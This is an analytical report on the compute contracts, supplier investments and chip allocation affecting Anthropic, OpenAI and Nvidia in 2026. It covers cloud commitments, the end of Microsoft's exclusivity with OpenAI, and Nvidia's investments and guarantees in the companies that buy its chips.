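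Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic under an agreement signed in March 2026, on top of earlier investments. Its parent, Alphabet, does not disclose what the stake is worth. Cape Fear Advisors puts Alphabet's holdings in all private companies at about 31 percent of Alphabet's annual revenue, or roughly $125 billion, so Alphabet cannot be valuing its Anthropic stake at more than that on its books. Microsoft pledged in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

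Amazon has promised Anthropic up to a further $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, and Google has promised up to a further $20 billion, available until December 2030. Google's commitment shrinks by up to $10 billion if it uses its option to buy shares alongside the public offering. Google did buy shares then, so its remaining commitment may be as low as $10 billion.

Google and six other suppliers bought non-voting shares at the time of the offering for a combined $26.0 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. The others were Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD, Nvidia, the memory maker Micron and an arm of TSMC. The announcement did not give the amount each supplier spent. The shares give the suppliers no say in ordinary shareholder votes, in which the founders' company holds 50.1 percent of the voting power, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*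 (2026).

Owning shares in Anthropic gives the suppliers a reason to keep it healthy, and Amazon's reason is stronger than Google's. If Amazon's holding fell by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $24 billion, more than Anthropic will pay it in two average years. Amazon's own models are also weaker than Google's, so it would pick up fewer of the customers that Anthropic lost. Google owns all of Gemini but, under its cap, at most 14.99 percent of Anthropic. If a dollar of profit moved from Anthropic to Gemini, Google would gain the dollar and lose no more than 15 cents through its shares. The cloud income that Google would lose if Anthropic declined probably protects Anthropic better than Google's shares do.

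### Why the published totals differ

Totals for Anthropic's commitments published within three weeks of each other ranged from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave an older figure of $517 billion, from before the prospectus.

| Total | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn, 26 October | Cloud purchases |
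| $542–567 billion | Forlini, 26 October | $417 billion of contracts, plus capacity for 2028–2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, 26 October | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's amendment, 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, but not some later estimated payments |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's amendment, 10 November | The same, updated |

The October prospectus left the overall total blank, so journalists added up the agreements. Kahn's lower figure of $475 billion includes $389.9 billion for four suppliers. This equals the October minimums for Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon and Microsoft plus the $120.5 billion maximum for SpaceX, which Anthropic may never pay in full. The rest covers smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda. Kahn's higher figure appears to add two amounts to the $475 billion, the $125.2 billion of rent under Anthropic Direct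 and the top estimate of $150 billion for TPU capacity from 2028, since the three come to $750 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the same prospectus.

Anthropic supplied the missing figure, $895.4 billion, a week later. It covers purchase commitments and leases signed "as of and after September 30, 2026", nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Google's minimum rose by only $6.8 billion between the two versions, so most of the increase from the October totals probably reflects agreements that the journalists had not counted. Some of these are hard to find. Cape Fear Advisors learned of an $11.6 billion commitment to the network company Akamai from Akamai's filings, because Anthropic's prospectus does not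 name Akamai.

Forlini dates the $417 billion of contracts to 31 December 2025, but Anthropic cannot have signed them all by then, because Google's contract dates from March 2026 and Amazon's from April. The date is more likely the end of the financial year from which the prospectus counted. Her figure is $58 billion below Kahn's count of cloud purchases from the same prospectus, and the difference has no obvious cause. According to an earlier report, Anthropic had promised Google $200 billion over five years. Zinner could not establish whether that sum covered the same agreements as the much lower minimum in the prospectus.

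The November totals are the best guide to what Anthropic has signed, but not all of that spending is certain. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) puts the conditional and terminable agreements at $213.8 billion. Without them, the $895.4 billion total falls to roughly $682 billion. The published total also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports separately. These payments presumably include the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, and adding them to the published total brings it above $1 trillion.

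Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its $900.9 billion in compute commitments before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. It began that period with $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and has since raised about $118 billion by selling shares, so it can cover the first year without difficulty, but its ability to pay in later years depends on how fast it grows.

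### Whether Google puts its own needs first

Anthropic warns that suppliers may "prioritize their own compute needs". This risk is most serious with Google, which trains one of the leading models on TPUs, the same type of chip it rents to Anthropic. Google must divide its TPUs among Google DeepMind, products such as search, other cloud customers and Anthropic.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 DeepMind used about 1.58 million of the 3.44 million H100-equivalents that Google had in operation, which left about 1.86 million for Google's other businesses and all its cloud customers. DeepMind's share is uncertain, so the remainder could have been between 1.1 million and 2.3 million. The estimates cover Google's Nvidia chips as well as its TPUs, and they do not separate Anthropic from other customers. Even an exact count would not show who had to wait when chips ran short.

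Google's rental of Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX suggests it was short of at least one kind of computing capacity. It may have wanted them for cloud customers whose software runs on Nvidia chips. If so, Google chose to pay a competitor $920 million a month instead of turning customers away or taking machines from its researchers, which is mildly reassuring for Anthropic. But a company that rents at that price has little spare capacity. The GPUs would relieve a shortage of TPUs only if Google moved some of its own work onto them.

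Anthropic's own shortage in the spring of 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Its cloud contract with Google took effect in April, a month before it turned to SpaceX. Google owned about four times as much compute as Anthropic used, yet it could not or would not provide enough immediately. Google might have been keeping compute for Gemini, but it is at least as likely that its existing chips were already in use and that new ones would take months to make and install.

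Google's later conduct suggests that it was not deliberately trying to cut off Anthropic's supply. It kept amending the contract until October, while Anthropic's minimum rose, and it agreed to let Broadcom supply TPUs to Anthropic outside Google's cloud. But these agreements mostly concern future capacity, and Anthropic's warning is about who gets priority in a shortage. Delivery schedules and penalties for late delivery would be better evidence, but Anthropic does not appear to have published them. Rijo's list of the contracts filed with the prospectus includes financing agreements and a chip lease, but no cloud contract.

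### What the suppliers can learn

Anthropic also warns that what suppliers learn about its business and its need for compute "could inform their competitive strategies". Even without reading Anthropic's code or data, a cloud provider knows how many chips Anthropic has ordered and when they should arrive, which gives it a rough idea of the size and timing of future training runs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their own clouds, so they can see which of their customers prefer it to the suppliers' own models.

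The financing agreements also give Google and Amazon information about Anthropic, because both need figures to check whether it has met the revenue and capacity targets tied to their further funding. Anthropic has had to publish its revenue every quarter since its public offering, so seeing that figure early is now less useful to Google. Anthropic's orders for chips due in two or three years are more sensitive, because a competitor could use them to time its own model releases or price changes.

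### Moving work between four kinds of chip

Anthropic protects itself mainly with software that spreads its work over several types of chip. It calls this software a "proprietary orchestration layer". Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips each need their own low-level code, and a program tuned for one may run slowly on another or not at all, so Anthropic has to adapt and test its models for each type. This is expensive, but it lets the company send a task to whichever suitable chips are cheaper or available.

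The software cannot create spare capacity. Google accounts for nearly half of the average yearly minimums under the three cloud contracts. If Google's machines became unavailable, Amazon and Microsoft could take over the work only if Anthropic had idle chips there or they could provide more at short notice. Anthropic would probably have to cut back on research or limit customers' use, as it did in the spring.

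The minimum payments also mean that Anthropic gains little by threatening to leave during a contract. If it moved work from Google to Amazon because Google's service was poor, it would still owe Google the full minimum unless the failure amounted to a serious breach. Being able to switch suppliers gives Anthropic more bargaining power before it signs, when it can compare offers for four types of chip and choose where to place its next order.

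### Anthropic Direct

Under its Anthropic Direct plan, Anthropic would lease chips in data centres that partners provide and manage, so its competitors would not run those sites. It began signing agreements for the plan around the end of September 2026. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. That is about $25 billion a year, while the combined minimums for the three clouds average about $34 billion a year. Direct would therefore be a major source of compute if the partners deliver, and Anthropic expects Direct's share to grow.

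Neither Google nor Amazon could reassign machines at these sites to its own researchers, and each would see less of Anthropic's day-to-day use of them. Anthropic would instead rely on landlords and lenders. In one deal, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were reportedly raising about $36 billion of debt for a company set up to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Augment Pulse lists the reported locations as New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. If such financing fell through, the sites could open late or not at all.

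Google would keep some influence even over TPUs in buildings it does not run. It designs each new generation and could supply DeepMind first, leaving Anthropic with older chips for a time. Anthropic could turn to Trainium, Nvidia or AMD chips, but TSMC makes all of those too. Anthropic Direct also does not shorten the existing cloud contracts, under which Anthropic will owe minimum payments to Google and Microsoft until 2033 and to Amazon until 2036.

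## OpenAI moves from one cloud supplier to many

Anthropic divides its work among several clouds. OpenAI, by contrast, relied for years on Microsoft, which was its exclusive provider of computing capacity until January 2025 (NBC San Diego, 2025). OpenAI has since built up contracts worth about $730 billion, roughly a third of that with Microsoft.

### What each company got from exclusivity

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI was a research organisation with almost no sales. The deal gave OpenAI money and the use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so it did not have to build data centres. In exchange, OpenAI agreed to buy computing only from Microsoft, to share revenue and to let Microsoft use its technology in products such as the Copilot assistants. Hyde's *Microsoft and OpenAI continue partnership to "drive the next phase of AI"* lists the technology rights, the use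 of Azure and the revenue sharing as parts of the 2019 agreement that still applied in 2025. Microsoft eventually committed $13.0 billion in funding and had paid $11.9 billion of it by June 2026, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2026).

The companies' agreement had also restricted Microsoft. When they revised it in October 2025, they announced that Microsoft could "now independently pursue AGI", which implies that it previously could not. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people at most kinds of work. While OpenAI relied on Microsoft for machines, Microsoft had therefore relied on OpenAI for its most advanced models.

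Exclusivity also covered sales. Many businesses use OpenAI's models through an API, which lets their own software send requests to a model. OpenAI could offer its API only on Azure, so Amazon and Google could not sell the same service from their clouds. Microsoft and OpenAI first loosened the limits on what OpenAI could buy, and more than a year later they ended the limits on where it could sell.

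### How OpenAI gained the right to buy elsewhere

On 21 January, Microsoft (2025) announced that its exclusivity on new capacity would become a right of first refusal. This let OpenAI buy capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it (heise online, *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft*). Microsoft also "approved OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity", mainly for research and training, so OpenAI had evidently needed permission to develop its own data centres. OpenAI also made a new commitment to Azure, which Microsoft called large but did not quantify.

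President Trump announced the Stargate project that day. McKay reports in *Microsoft is No Longer OpenAI's Exclusive Cloud Provider* that the joint venture planned to invest $500 billion in American AI data centres over four years, with $100 billion available immediately. DatacenterDynamics lists OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX as the equity investors. Microsoft was only a technology partner. OpenAI's later contract with Oracle is part of Stargate, so adding its value to the $500 billion would count some of the same data centres twice.

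Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on 28 October 2025, after nine months, as part of a restructuring that turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. OpenAI could then sign with any provider without offering Microsoft the work first. It also promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft (2025) announced the purchase and the end of its right in a single sentence, which suggests that OpenAI agreed to one in exchange for the other.

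After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the new company, a stake then worth around $135 billion. It also extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It could now build AGI alone or with other partners, and could use OpenAI's technology to do so. Until OpenAI declared AGI, models built with that technology had to stay under a limit on computing power, but the limit was well above what anyone then used to train a leading model.

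### How OpenAI gained the right to sell elsewhere

The October agreement kept OpenAI's API on Microsoft's Azure cloud but let OpenAI run its other products on any cloud. The restriction became awkward early in 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI. In a joint statement that day, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that Azure would still host all "stateless" API requests, which a model answers without stored memory of earlier ones, including requests that came through the partnership with Amazon.

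On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment that removed the restriction and lets OpenAI offer every product on any cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can offer similar rights to others. Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner", and new OpenAI products normally appear on Azure first.

Under the amendment, Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft until 2030, at the same percentage as before but with a cap on the total. Under the October terms, these payments would have ended once an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, but reaching AGI no longer ends them.

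Microsoft's position is still unusual because its licence lets it use OpenAI's models in products that compete with OpenAI's. Google and Amazon, by comparison, can guess at Anthropic's plans from its chip orders. The October terms also gave Microsoft rights to the models' weights (the numbers that training produces) and to confidential research methods until 2030 or the verification of AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI can move its computing away from Microsoft, but that would not restore its exclusive control of this technology.

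### Whether Microsoft held OpenAI back

According to heise online, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained several times about a lack of computing capacity before the January 2025 change. McKay also mentions tensions between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft was the exclusive supplier, so any shortage meant it had not met OpenAI's demand, but the complaints alone don't show whether it was unable or unwilling to.

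Microsoft's own account suggests some of both. On an earnings call in October 2025, its executives said they expected cloud shortages to last beyond June 2026 (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*). Finance chief Amy Hood said the shortage hit Azure hardest because Microsoft gave capacity first to its own products, including Copilot, security software and the programming site GitHub (summarised in StatementDog, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*). Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers may also put their own products first. However, Hood did not say that OpenAI was among the Azure customers who waited, and Copilot itself ran largely on OpenAI's models.

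Microsoft said it had turned down some large orders on purpose. On its earnings call, an analyst asked about big contracts that had reportedly gone to other hyperscalers, the obvious example being OpenAI's order with Oracle. Chief executive Satya Nadella answered that Microsoft wanted data centres it could use for many kinds of customers, and would be selective about demand that was too concentrated. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports that he also said the company had to fund its own research and models, and that he felt better the day after each refusal.

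Nadella's explanation is plausible. A supplier that fills its data centres with one customer's work has a serious problem if that customer leaves or cannot pay. Microsoft also owned over a quarter of OpenAI and took a share of its revenue, so it would have lost money by weakening OpenAI. The shortage was real and affected even the products that Hood said came first. In June 2026 Microsoft turned to Amazon's cloud for extra GitHub capacity (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*).

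Microsoft probably slowed OpenAI's growth, but mainly by limiting how much it would build for one customer. There is little sign that it tried to harm OpenAI, though that would have been little comfort while OpenAI had no other supplier to turn to. Microsoft still warns in its annual report that, while capacity is short, it "may modify capacity allocations, deployment priorities, pricing" and other arrangements with customers.

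### Microsoft as a competitor

Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report. Its 2026 report names no companies when discussing AI competition, referring only to groups such as "frontier model providers", some of which are also partners. Competition between Microsoft and OpenAI has nevertheless become more direct. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, presented Microsoft's new models in June as a result of its freedom to compete. By late July, Microsoft had announced more than a dozen MAI models, including its first reasoning model, according to its investor call transcript (Microsoft, 2026).

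Nadella told investors on that call that "every model is substitutable" in Microsoft's new system. He said a small MAI model did the most common tasks in Excel about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, at a much lower cost. The comparison is Microsoft's own and covers only routine work. So far, Microsoft is taking over the frequent, cheap requests, while GitHub Copilot users can still choose OpenAI and Anthropic models when they need a more capable one.

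Microsoft also sells Anthropic's models in the same catalogue as OpenAI's, so OpenAI's largest competitor can win customers through OpenAI's oldest supplier. The number of customers building with models from more than one company grew fivefold in the first seven months of 2026. Microsoft's Maia 200 chip now runs both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own MAI models, so the two companies also compete for time on those chips, which Microsoft has to divide between them.

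OpenAI's payments give Microsoft a strong reason to keep supplying it. Corden's *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-sharing payments, was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, or about 7 percent of its total revenue. OpenAI paid another $10 billion in the next three months, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). This was about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter.

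OpenAI matters still more to Microsoft's future sales. At the end of June, Microsoft's business customers had signed for $678 billion of services that it had not yet delivered. That backlog had grown by 84 percent in a year, which implies a total of about $368 billion a year earlier. Without OpenAI, it had grown by only 25 percent. Even if none of the earlier backlog had come from OpenAI, the other customers' orders would have reached only about $461 billion. OpenAI must therefore account for at least $217 billion, or nearly a third of the backlog.

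### The new contracts

The most complete public count, AIStockWire's unofficial mid-November tally *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), puts OpenAI's compute contracts at $730.4 billion. The tally uses announced values, including amounts described as "up to", so OpenAI may end up paying less. It leaves out OpenAI's deals with the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, some of which involve shares.

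| Supplier | Value | Share of total | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | 41% | Five years |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | 34% | No term announced |
| Amazon | $138 billion | 19% | $38 billion over seven years, $100 billion over eight |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | 6% | Partly cancellable |
| Google | No figure published | Not counted | None published |

The tally combines Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic into one sum of $248 billion. Anthropic's minimum is $110 billion, which leaves $138 billion for OpenAI. This matches the combined value of the two contracts that OpenAI and Amazon announced in November 2025 and early 2026. With that figure, the five suppliers' contracts add up exactly to the $730.4 billion.

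CoreWeave said in September 2025 that its contracts with OpenAI were worth up to $22.4 billion. Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips that run trained models very fast, accounts for about $20 billion if its deal has not changed. OpenAI added Google's cloud to its suppliers in the summer of 2025. Microsoft's total may be higher than the table shows, because the $250 billion came on top of earlier commitments.

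Amazon now owns part of OpenAI as well as supplying it. By the end of July 2026, it had completed a $50 billion investment for a stake of roughly 5 percent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. The investment is more than a third of what OpenAI has agreed to spend with Amazon. Amazon also holds a much more valuable stake in Anthropic, so it profits if either company does well.

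OpenAI's spending forecasts, which are separate from its contracts, have risen quickly. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a forecast of $750 billion. A company presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The presentation counted infrastructure as well as computing power, which may explain part of the increase. The forecasts match the scale of OpenAI's plans. According to Parekh, the company told investors in April that it aimed for 30 gigawatts by 2030, about 16 times what it had at the end of 2025.

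### How free OpenAI is now

OpenAI no longer needs Microsoft's consent to buy, build or sell elsewhere. It also depends less on competitors. Microsoft and Amazon, which both offer their own models, account for 53 percent of the contract value in the tally, and Oracle, a neutral seller, accounts for most of the rest. If Microsoft again decided to build less than OpenAI wanted, OpenAI could order from another supplier.

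OpenAI would still struggle to replace a large supplier quickly. Oracle and Microsoft together hold three quarters of the contract value, and neither Amazon nor the smaller suppliers could take over that much work at short notice. OpenAI has in effect moved from one very large supplier to two, and a smaller third one.

The larger change is in how much OpenAI has promised to pay. Spread evenly, the Oracle contract alone costs $60 billion a year, while OpenAI expected revenue of only about $36 billion in 2026. OpenAI's July presentation implies that it will spend an average of around $200 billion a year on compute and infrastructure from 2027 to 2030, if it spends the $50 billion it had planned for 2026. Its revenue would have to grow by about 77 percent a year for four years to reach the $350 billion it forecasts for 2030.

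Suppliers and their lenders carry much of the risk. In the July presentation, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in between 2026 and 2030. That was $27 billion less than it had projected in May, even though its planned compute bill was well above February's target. Stan explains that OpenAI's partners finance much of the construction. Oracle, for instance, must pay for data centres before OpenAI's rent can cover them.

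Investors have questioned whether Oracle can afford this, and *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) describes the financing as among the most closely scrutinised. In November, after raising $20 billion, Oracle said the OpenAI contract was fully funded and dismissed in advance any report to the contrary (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). If Oracle is right, it can build the capacity, but whether OpenAI can pay for it depends on OpenAI's sales.

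The suppliers' shares already seem to react to news about those sales. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, when investors had been quoting about $70 billion. Cape Fear Advisors reports that CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent that day and Oracle's 6 percent, but cautions that the timing does not prove the news caused the falls. The two revenue figures differed because investors had raised OpenAI's to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners, not because OpenAI had lost customers.

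Less is known about how firmly OpenAI's contracts bind it. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, based on Anthropic's share-sale filings. OpenAI has made no such filing, and no public document gives the cancellation terms for its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which total $688 billion. Those terms may be as strict as Anthropic's, or they may let OpenAI postpone or drop capacity it turns out not to need.

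On the public evidence, Microsoft can no longer limit OpenAI's growth, but OpenAI has taken on commitments that it can meet only by growing very fast. If it falls short, Oracle would have good reason to renegotiate, because few other tenants could take on $60 billion of capacity a year. Microsoft could be stricter, because it gets nearly 90 percent of its cloud revenue from customers other than frontier developers.

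## Nvidia sells to every rival and invests in several

OpenAI now rents from many clouds, but most of the machines it uses there contain Nvidia chips. Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX also use Nvidia chips. Nvidia's own AI models, called Nemotron, are not among the leading ones, so the company is close to a neutral seller. It can still affect competition between developers by choosing who gets new chips first and which buyers to support financially.

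Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to 25 October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct production costs, was 74.8 percent. Jensen Huang, who had led the company since 1993, resigned five days before it published these results, after reports of affairs that raised national-security concerns (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*). The finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. She raised the forecast for next financial year's revenue growth from 70 to 75 percent (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia*).

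### How large Nvidia's share is

Published estimates of Nvidia's share run from 39 to 95 percent because they measure different markets. The research firm Futurum's estimate of 95 percent, which 郑 (2026) cites in *没有黄仁勋的英伟达，还能守住芯片霸主地位吗？*, covers only data-centre GPUs. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) counts computing power from every kind of AI chip. Michael Cembalest, a strategist at JPMorgan, estimates that Nvidia's share of AI computing contracts fell from 83 to 39 percent, as reported in Eastmoney's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026).

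| What the estimate counts | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Data-centre GPUs | 95% |
| Revenue from AI chips, 2023–2025 | 83% |
| AI computing power | About 60% |
| Compute that frontier developers have contracted to buy | 39% |

Cembalest read the difference between 83 and 39 percent as a sign that Nvidia's share could shrink sharply. Part of the difference arises because the 83 percent figure covers all buyers, while the 39 percent figure covers only frontier developers, some of which already relied heavily on other chips.

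Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia chips provided roughly 39 to 72 percent of the five largest developers' compute at the end of 2025. The lower figure is the combined share of OpenAI and SpaceX, which used almost only Nvidia chips. The upper figure adds all of Meta's compute, all of Anthropic's except Trainium, and a quarter of Google DeepMind's. The quarter assumes that DeepMind has the same mix of chips as Google as a whole, where TPUs provide about three quarters of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. A future Nvidia share of 39 percent would therefore be a decline, but probably a much smaller one than Cembalest's comparison suggests.

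### How Nvidia decides who gets chips

TSMC's output limits how many chips Nvidia can sell, and buyers have wanted more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30 percent that year. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said Nvidia served customers in the order they placed their orders rather than auctioning its chips. Nvidia might serve someone else first if a customer's data centre was not ready. He had told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in sending them to unfinished sites.

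Tesla's experience in 2024 broadly fits this account. CNBC reported that Musk had told Nvidia to send 12,000 H100 processors reserved for Tesla to his companies X and xAI instead. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on. Readiness mattered more than the original order, but the buyer, not Nvidia, made that decision. Musk could also pass a place in the queue from one of his companies to another, which a developer with a single business cannot do.

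Other accounts suggest that personal access helps. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told analysts in September 2024 that he and Musk had begged Huang for GPUs over dinner. Huang later denied that anyone had begged and said they only needed to place an order. Even by his account, two large customers could discuss their needs with him over dinner, which few start-ups could do.

Jonathan Ross, who founded the chip company Groq, alleged in the Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that buyers had to pay Nvidia a year ahead and feared slower deliveries if Nvidia learned they were talking to a competitor. Ross was trying to sell a competing chip, and he was describing other companies' fears, not a delay he could document. Nvidia has since licensed Groq's technology and hired him.

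In July 2025 CoreWeave, which Nvidia partly owned, became the first cloud provider to install Nvidia's GB300 systems. Nvidia may have supplied it early because of that stake, or because CoreWeave designs its data centres around Nvidia's machines and installs them quickly.

After Huang resigned, Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's supply-chain deals "were a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", as Tangermann (2026) reports in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*. This most naturally refers to deals with Nvidia's own suppliers, so it is weak evidence about how the company treats customers. But if customers had similar understandings with Huang, they now have to find out whether Kress will honour them.

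### Competition inquiries

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and penalised buyers that did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia said that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whichever product suits them best. It also denied receiving a subpoena. French competition officials had reportedly searched Nvidia's offices in France a year earlier.

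China's market regulator went further in September 2025, announcing a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions attached to its purchase of the networking company Mellanox, which included fair supply to Chinese customers. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects. None of these inquiries is known to have established that Nvidia delayed a buyer's chips to punish the buyer.

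In 2026, US securities regulators opened an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, not into competition. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, according to AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026).

### What Nvidia has promised and what it has paid

Nvidia's investments in developers began with large announcements, and some of the money never followed.

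| Recipient | Announcement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $100 billion, in steps as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts (September 2025) | A $30 billion investment, agreed in February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Up to $10 billion (November 2025) | Part of it in a funding round in February 2026; more shares in November 2026 |
| SpaceX's AI business | Up to $2 billion, according to press reports (October 2025) | A share of xAI's $20 billion funding round in January 2026, amount undisclosed |

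Nvidia's proposed investment in OpenAI shrank the most. The $100 billion figure came from a non-binding letter of intent, and Huang said in March 2026 that the full sum was probably no longer on offer. Nvidia's stake in xAI became a stake in SpaceX when SpaceX acquired xAI.

Nvidia's entire share portfolio, including its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, was worth nearly $100 billion in October 2026, according to Parekh, who cites The Information. Nvidia discloses little about its relationships with individual companies. Anthropic's prospectus names Nvidia, but Cape Fear Advisors found that Nvidia had last named Anthropic in its November 2025 quarterly report.

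Nvidia has invested or promised about $7 billion directly in AI cloud companies, but it supports them much more through guarantees. By the end of its July quarter, it had given guarantees and other commitments worth up to $164.5 billion to help new data centres get built. Some oblige Nvidia to pay the landlord if a tenant defaults, and others to buy computing capacity. In September 2025, for instance, it agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, in an arrangement with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Nvidia may never have to pay out on a guarantee, but if it did, demand for AI would be weak and its own sales would probably be falling.

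### Where an invested dollar goes

Critics call these arrangements circular financing because a supplier invests in customers that then buy its products. Suppose that Nvidia pays one dollar for new shares in a specialist cloud company, and that lenders will cover an illustrative 80 percent of the price of GPUs.

1. The cloud adds four borrowed dollars to Nvidia's dollar and buys five dollars' worth of GPUs.
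2. Nvidia books five dollars of revenue and, at its current margin, about $3.74 of gross profit.
3. A developer such as Anthropic rents the GPUs, and the cloud uses the rent to repay its lenders.

In the second step, Nvidia gets its dollar back, along with four dollars from the lenders. If the developer stops paying and the cloud company fails, Nvidia loses its investment and may owe rent under a guarantee, but it keeps the money from the sale. The lenders take most of the loss. If the developer's own customers keep paying, everyone gets their money back and the arrangement resembles ordinary supplier credit.

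Money that Nvidia invests in a developer is harder to trace. Anthropic can spend it on salaries, Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs. Almost all the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025 were Nvidia's, so more of an investment in OpenAI would return to Nvidia, though only after passing through one or two cloud providers.

Nvidia's investments and guarantees are too small to explain most of its sales. Its whole share portfolio is worth less than one quarter's revenue, and its direct investments in AI cloud companies come to about 6 percent of that. The guarantees are larger, at about 1.4 times a quarter's revenue, and matter most to small cloud companies that could not otherwise borrow. Without Nvidia's support, some of the newest data centres would probably open later or not at all.

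### The Lambda and Volta contracts

In late August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay the specialist cloud company Lambda $35 billion for computing over six years, or about $5.8 billion a year. Hut 8 is building the data centre in Texas. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia will lease the site from Hut 8 and that Lambda will pay Nvidia for access. Lambda rents out Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia owns shares in both Lambda and Anthropic. Nvidia therefore profits from the chips and is both Hut 8's tenant and Lambda's landlord. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Committed $35 Billion to Compute It Has Not Raised the Money For*, rightly puts Nvidia on both sides of the trade.

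This structure solves a credit problem. Hut 8 gets a tenant with more than enough cash to pay the rent, which makes it easier to borrow for construction. Lambda gets a building it might not have been able to lease alone, and Anthropic gets Nvidia chips without buying from a cloud company that competes with it. But the contract may end early. In November the analyst Nick Patience pointed out that, according to Anthropic's amended filing, Lambda had missed a lease deadline, which gave Anthropic the right to terminate.

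Anthropic has a similar contract with Nscale, worth up to $44.6 billion, at a site in West Virginia. It depends on financing that Nscale had not yet found. Together the two contracts are worth up to $79.5 billion, which is about 37 percent of Anthropic's total for conditional and terminable agreements if that total includes both in full.

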